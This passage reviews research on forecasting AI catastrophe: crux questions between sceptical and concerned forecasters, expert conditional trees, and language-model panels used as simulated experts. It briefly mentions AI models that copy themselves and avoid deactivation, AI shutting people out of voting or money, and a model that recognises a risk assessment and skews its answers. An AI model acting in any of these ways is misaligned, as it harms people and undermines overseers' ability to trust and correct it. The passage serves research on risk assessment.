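0.25 × 0.086 + 0.75 × 0.012 ≈ 0.031,

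which is also how much she should expect the answer to improve her logarithmic score. The most that any question could be worth to her is 0.500, the value of learning for certain whether AI will cause extinction. This question therefore captures about 6% of the maximum.

A question about a more shocking event can be less informative. If she gave a 1% chance to an event that would raise her estimate to 90%, that question would capture only about 2% of the maximum, because she would almost certainly learn only that the event hadn't happened.

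### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being deactivated "in the wild". It had the highest expected convergence for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The table shows the pair in the middle of the ranking, under aliases given by the researchers.

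| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators reach this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe by 2100, current estimate | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A "yes" would push the two further apart. They come closer only if the answer is "no", and then because Yael worries less. Rosenberg and colleagues use a compromise of 22% for the chance of a "yes", which makes the expected gap about 21.7 points, one point less than now. (Their own measure, which uses logarithms, puts the reduction at 5.35%.)

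Even that one-point narrowing depends on whose forecast about the dangerous abilities we use. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, while with Blake's 15% it is 20.9. By the averaging rule, Yael can't expect to become less worried on average. If Yael did, Yael's estimate should already be lower. Only Blake, who thinks a "yes" is less likely, expects Yael's estimate to fall.

The same rule limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or above. The median sceptic would have moved from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found these abilities, but gave that only a 1% chance of happening.

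The most informative question for each side was whether experts it trusted would change their minds. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say they had halved their estimates by 2030. The sceptics' question was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more. Neither group trusted the other's authorities as much as its own. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers wouldn't have changed their estimates at all, so that question was expected to widen the disagreement for the middle pair by about 10%.

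Cruxes about whether other superforecasters will change their minds are rather unsatisfying. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mostly treat such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence. That is plausible, but the evidence would then be the real crux, and nobody has said what it is. These cruxes also won't help if every superforecaster is waiting for the others to change their minds first.

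Some popular questions had no informational value for the median member of either group, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Participants also disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk of catastrophe. Of the 22, ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign that AI was becoming dangerously powerful, others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

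### Agreement about AI, disagreement about the century

Despite their different headline numbers, both groups expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 (the median probabilities were 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). They disagreed about what would follow. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said it would never happen.

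The sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might choose not to use powerful AI widely or find it too expensive. They gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, compared with 4% among the concerned group.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes caused by AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average human wellbeing to below 4 out of 10. The figures are medians, so the columns don't have to add up to 100%.

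| When a bad outcome first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Over a thousand years, the groups' totals are close, at 40% and 30%. But much of the sceptics' total falls after 2200, and no forecaster has a track record that far ahead, so the agreement is probably less reliable than it looks. The table still suggests that many sceptics see AI as a serious danger that will develop slowly. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. For people who think like this, the hundredfold gap may matter less to policy than it seems.

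The two groups' differences over timing came from different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned began from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned also gave more weight to arguments with many theoretical steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. This helps explain why many hours of discussion changed so little. More theory won't do much to persuade someone who discounts theory on principle, and a demonstration of dangerous behaviour may take years to arrive.

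### Building a tree from one expert's fears

In a related project, the institute worked with one expert at a time instead of with pairs of opponents. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. A conditional tree is a diagram that branches at each possible event, with a new probability of the final outcome at the end of every branch.

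The interviewer first asks for the expert's probability of extinction from AI by 2100. The expert then suggests events that could happen by an early date, usually 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. Each event must have at least a 10% chance of happening, which is meant to keep out vivid but unlikely scenarios. The expert picks the best event, or combines several, and gives a new probability of extinction assuming it has happened. They then repeat the process for two later dates, typically 2050 and 2070.

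The resulting ideas are often vague. One expert worried about a "warning shot" in which AI systems take control of some administrative part of people's lives. The institute's question writers turned this into a list of measurable events, any of which would count if it happened by 2030. In one, AI systems prevent at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. In another, they lock at least 1% of a country's people out of their money for a year.

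The interviews produced 75 questions. The interviewers later regretted not asking experts how likely each event was, which is needed to calculate a question's value, so they surveyed other people to get these probabilities. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers used these quick forecasts to help draw up a shortlist. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. Respondents often broke the averaging rule at first, so the survey software prompted them to revise answers that couldn't be right.

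Seven superforecasters also worked through all 16 combinations of "yes" and "no" for four of the best questions. If all four events happened, their average estimate would rise almost elevenfold, and if none did, it would fall by about 70%. The adversarial collaboration didn't include such combinations, so it can't show how much several surprises together would have narrowed the gap.

### Are these questions better than the popular ones?

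McCaslin and colleagues compared their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. The superforecasters rated the questions, and the table shows the top three from the interviews and the top two from the sites.

| Question | Origin | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the world's response doesn't noticeably reduce the risk | Interviews | 6.34% |
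| AI systems shut many people out of voting, their money or other basics by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | Forecasting sites | 0.28% |
| An AI passes a Turing test set for a well-known bet before 2030 | Forecasting sites | 0.27% |

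Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.025). Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but chance could explain that result (p = 0.10).

One superforecaster had a large influence on the first comparison. This respondent gave the administrative "warning shot" only a 0.5% chance, but said it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The question was therefore worth 25% of the maximum to this respondent, compared with an average of about 0.5% for the other seven. Without this answer, the ninefold advantage would shrink to roughly sixfold.

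The selection also favoured the interview questions. The eight superforecasters who rated the interview finalists had helped choose them, whereas the questions from the sites were chosen only for popularity. As a check, McCaslin and colleagues included two interview questions drawn at random from the bottom half of the list. These scored 0.02% and 0.26%, no better than typical questions from the sites. So the best interview questions seem to score higher than popular ones, but there is little evidence that a typical interview question does. The method is still useful to organisers who can write 75 questions and discard most of them.

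A good question for one group may be a poor one for another. Concerned experts rated the question of whether there would be no aligned artificial general intelligence by 2070 at almost 15% of the maximum, but the superforecasters rated it at 0.37%.

### Who chose the participants?

Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants because they disagreed, so the 0.12% and 20% estimates don't show what superforecasters or AI experts in general believe. The ratings in the second project came from equally small groups, and no difference between individual questions was statistically significant after McCaslin and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. Sceptics in both projects cared most about concrete harms, but the second result doesn't strongly confirm the first, because the eight superforecasters who rated the interview questions had all been in the adversarial collaboration.

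Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also pays for work on reducing AI risk, funded both projects. Its staff recommended concerned participants and reading for the sceptics, and one of the question sessions was with an expert from the foundation. If this affected the result, it should have helped persuade the sceptics, so it can't explain why they hardly changed their minds. But the foundation's involvement made the project a better test of whether sceptics would change their minds than of whether concerned people would. The sceptics did more than twice as many hours of work as the concerned participants, and much of their extra reading was material supporting the other side.

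### Do people update as they said they would?

Most of these cruxes run until 2030. They can resolve "yes" early but can resolve "no" only at the deadline, and a "no" is the answer that would bring Blake and Yael closer together. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying participants again as the questions resolve, to compare their new estimates with the ones they said they would hold.

Cruxes may miss much of what changes people's minds, though the evidence comes from only two people. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, two of the seven superforecasters who worked on the combinations roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether the news or the exercise of thinking through scenarios was responsible. Of the 13 interview questions that the superforecasters had rated in detail, only two were about events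 they expected to raise their estimates that much on average, and the two who changed their estimates did so without any of the listed events happening.

Experts may also fail to update as they said they would if an event turns out differently from how they imagined it. If asked to assume that an AI model can avoid being deactivated, a worried expert may picture a model that defeats a government, while a sceptic may picture one that copies itself to a second rented server. One sceptic, under the alias James, objected that the abilities in the METR question might exist only in a very weak form. If evaluators report those abilities, James could reasonably decide that the real finding is less alarming than the one in the question. An expert who doesn't want to change her mind could say the same, so organisers would learn more by asking in advance which versions of the event would lead experts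 to update.

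## Can language models stand in for a panel of experts?

The superforecasters and AI safety researchers who looked for cruxes each spent dozens of hours on one question about extinction. A risk model can need hundreds of estimates, and the release of a more capable AI system can make all of them out of date. Some researchers have started asking language models such questions instead, because the models can answer thousands in a day and answer them again whenever the evidence changes.

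Human panels are slow and expensive at that scale. *Scalable Delphi* cites a US risk assessment of five nuclear plants, published in 1990, that took several hundred experts several years. In the ransomware study, each of the nine human experts had to make 50 estimates for a single risk model, and Murray and colleagues had eight more models to fill in. Jackson and colleagues also considered using skilled generalist forecasters, but people at their workshop weren't sure that generalists could judge how much an AI system helps with one step of a cyberattack. Some also had doubts about simulated experts, though interest in testing them was strong.

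### How a simulated panel works

*Scalable Delphi*, by Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz, runs the whole procedure with language models. It gives each of five copies of the same model a persona, a description of the expert to imitate. The cybersecurity panel consists of a defensive specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, an intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.

The five copies then follow the steps of a Delphi study. They give estimates with plausible ranges and written reasons, then revise their estimates after reading a summary from another copy acting as facilitator. The organisers take the mean or median of the final estimates.

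The prompts and reasons are all on record, so an analyst can remove one piece of evidence, run the panel of models again and see how far the estimate moves. The same test wouldn't work on human experts, because they can't forget a report they have already read.

### Predicting scores that the organisers already know

Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panel on questions with known answers, because nobody can check an estimate of the chance that a future attack will succeed. They used the hacking benchmarks Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym. CyberGym tests whether AI agents can write working exploits for known vulnerabilities. The researchers hid one agent's success rate, showed the panel the other agents' rates and asked it to estimate the missing one.

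The table shows the average error in percentage points, compared with simply guessing the average of the other agents.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 panel | Claude Opus 4.1 panel | Average of the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

The correlations between predicted and actual rates ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. On BountyBench, the correlation was high partly because agents find some types of task much easier than others. Within a single type, it was about 0.71.

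To test whether the panels used the evidence, Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and the benchmarks. The correlation then fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym. A negative correlation isn't surprising, because hiding a strong agent lowers the average of the rest, so always guessing that average would give a correlation of −1. Restoring the agents' names brought back most of the accuracy, while descriptions of the benchmarks alone made little difference.

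So the panels did well mainly because the models already knew a lot about which AI agents are strong. That is useful, but judging how a known agent ranks against others is much easier than estimating how many criminals will take up a new tool. On CyberGym, the panels did worst when the hidden agent was better than every agent they had been shown, and AI risk questions often concern systems more capable than any we have seen. The panellists' ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases. The test also used a single round, so it doesn't show whether discussion among simulated experts improves their estimates.

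### Agreement with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies of human experts. In one, Malcolm Murray and colleagues had asked two human panels how likely an attacker would be to develop working malware with help from AI systems of increasing ability. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from the first human panel by only 5 percentage points on average, and the Claude Opus 4.1 panel differed from it by 12.8. But the two human panels differed by 16.6 points, so the GPT-5.1 panel must have been at least 11.6 points from the second one.

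The second study was about how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050, under high warming, both simulated panels gave a median of about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 for the human experts. For 2300, the two simulated medians differed by a factor of 2.6. When Lorenz and Fritz added observations made since the original study, the GPT-5.1 estimates fell by 11% to 28%. This shows that a simulated panel can easily take in new evidence, but not that the new estimates are better, since nobody asked the human experts to reconsider theirs.

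The third was the ransomware study with nine human experts. Murray and colleagues had already run their own simulated panel on it, using five personas on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran only one round because a second had made little difference in early trials.

The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, and never more than 15% away. The simulated experts often gave lower estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, by as much as 70%. Because the risk model multiplies these quantities, the gap in total risk was larger. In some cases the human experts predicted an increase more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did.

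Lorenz and Fritz used the same questions, and their Claude Opus 4.1 panel predicted larger increases than the human experts when the attackers had more capable AI, so language models don't always underestimate such quantities. The prompts and the number of rounds also differed, so the choice of model may not be the only reason for the different result. An organiser who had run only one of these panels could have drawn the wrong conclusion about simulated experts in general.

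The simulated experts also gave inconsistent answers. Murray and colleagues told them that the attacker's AI could solve every task up to a given difficulty, so their estimates of how much it helped the attacker should never have fallen as the difficulty rose, but sometimes they did. The human experts were more consistent, perhaps because they saw all the tasks at once.

For two of the nine risk models, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the simulated estimates implied that the best AI systems of 2025 would reduce the risk. This was partly because the simulated experts expected the tools to mislead skilled attackers, and partly because they gave narrower ranges than the original data supported. Suppose that without AI an attack usually costs $1 million but has a 10% chance of costing $50 million, so the mean is $5.9 million. An expert who answers "$2 million" with a narrow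 range has doubled the usual cost but cut the mean by two-thirds. Human experts worked on only one of the nine models. For the other eight, simulated experts estimated AI's effect, and one human expert checked the estimates for implausible values.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing language models' forecasts of catastrophe on a public dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that the dashboard uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with at most one from each family. It started with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. The dashboard shows each model's forecasts and their unweighted median. The table compares the medians with the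 answers that LEAP's human experts gave to similar questions a few months earlier. A catastrophe again means the death of at least a tenth of the world's people.

| | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

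The individual forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). If the median was calculated the usual way, as the midpoint of the middle two forecasts, the other two models were both between 4.5% and 7.5%, so even Anthropic's two models differed by at least a factor of three.

The models also forecast how capable the best AI system will be in six months, and then estimated the risk if progress is faster than expected. When each model assumed a capability score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the combined probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise it from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

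The dashboard also covers smaller disasters, such as incidents that cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, sees this as an advantage because people can observe smaller losses and may learn from them about larger risks. This hope is reasonable for cyberattacks, where the same weaknesses could cause both small and large losses. It is less clear that a good record on fraud or data breaches would be a guide to the chance of losing control of AI.

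Harford gives the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 as less than 5%, although the institute reported 6% in September. The dashboard updates regularly, so the forecast may have fallen since. To tell whether such a change reflects news or random variation, the institute would need to know how much the answers vary when there is no news.

### How good are language models at forecasting?

In support of the dashboard, the Forecasting Research Institute points out that in July 2026 a language model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own forecasting benchmark. According to Epoch AI, some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and software generates the others from databases of things like armed conflicts, economic statistics and share prices. The outcomes are still unknown when the models answer, so the training data can't include them.

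This makes the result more convincing than some earlier claims. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a test on 177 past questions in which language models had a Brier score of 0.0934 and the human crowd had 0.0952. The models were ahead only after a statistical adjustment that the researchers didn't apply to the human forecasts. Without the adjustment, the models scored 0.0999. The articles the models searched may also have revealed some of the outcomes.

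But matching superforecasters on ForecastBench is evidence of skill on questions that resolve soon. In the persuasion tournament, accuracy on such questions had almost no relation to people's estimates of long-run risk. When more of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on existential risk. Until someone finds such a link, a model's record on next month's share prices is little reason to trust its 6% estimate over the human experts' 2%.

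### Two hundred models, few independent opinions

The strongest apparent consensus on AI risk now comes from language models. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general question about human extinction or disempowerment.

| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers (2023) |
|---|---|---|
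| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 4.6 | 23.0 |

Kauk thinks the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. The models were trained on much of the same text, including published surveys of AI researchers, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. If the answers were independent, the standard error of their average would be only 0.3 percentage points. The answers also vary less among newer models. The standard deviation was 5.5 points for models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 points for later ones. The newer models may have more information about the risk, but they may also share more training data or similar training methods.

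Under the formula for correlated experts, 241 models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 would be equivalent to about two independent experts, and five personas with a correlation of 0.9 to 1.1. These correlations are only illustrations, because similar answers don't show how correlated the errors are, for models or for people. Researchers could measure the real correlation on resolved forecasting questions by checking whether models tend to miss in the same direction.

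In the ransomware study, personas built on two companies' models made the same mistake. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay lose $550,000. When asked about the amount paid, four of the five GPT-5.1 personas and four of the five Claude Opus 4.1 personas started from the product of the two numbers, $165,000. Their agreement could have seemed to confirm a figure that was less than a third of the right one. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the models' reasoning. When they reworded the question, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6% of the human median.

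Giving a model different personas adds little variety to its answers. In the first round of the ransomware questions, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the exchange of summaries, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, while the difference between models fell only to 4.4. The personas had received no new evidence, so their near-agreement shouldn't make anyone more confident. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round answers and from the differences between models.

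Some of the remaining spread is probably noise. When Kauk asked each model the same question five times, nearly half of the variation in individual answers came from differences between runs of the same model at the same setting.

This also limits what meta-predictions could add. An organiser could ask each persona to predict the others' answers, but the personas share the same briefing and training, so none has private information for the predictions to reveal. A gap between answers and predictions would mostly reflect how the model imagines experts. The organiser could create private information by giving each persona different documents, but putting all the documents in one briefing would be simpler.

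### Matching the experts and matching the truth

The easiest way to test a simulated panel is to compare its answers with those of human experts, but human experts can be wrong. The domain experts in the persuasion tournament underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, and a simulated panel that reproduced their answers perfectly would have made the same error. Jackson and colleagues note that human experts disagree so much about AI-assisted cyberattacks that their estimates are an uncertain standard.

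Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the systems making the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed. A capable model might recognise that it is taking part in a risk assessment and give answers that serve some other aim. Kauk found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates of the risk, about 13% for a typical model at the top of the price range and 7% for one at the bottom. This is only weak evidence against the idea that capable models play down the danger, since training could push a model's answers in either direction.

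Simulated panels already have a more modest use, which is to test a questionnaire before experts see it. The misreading of the ransom question came to light because the language models wrote out their reasoning at length. One of the nine human experts may have misread it too, since that expert's estimate for some part of the model was about a third of the original figure. An organiser could run a questionnaire past several different language models, fix the questions they misread, and only then send it to the human experts.
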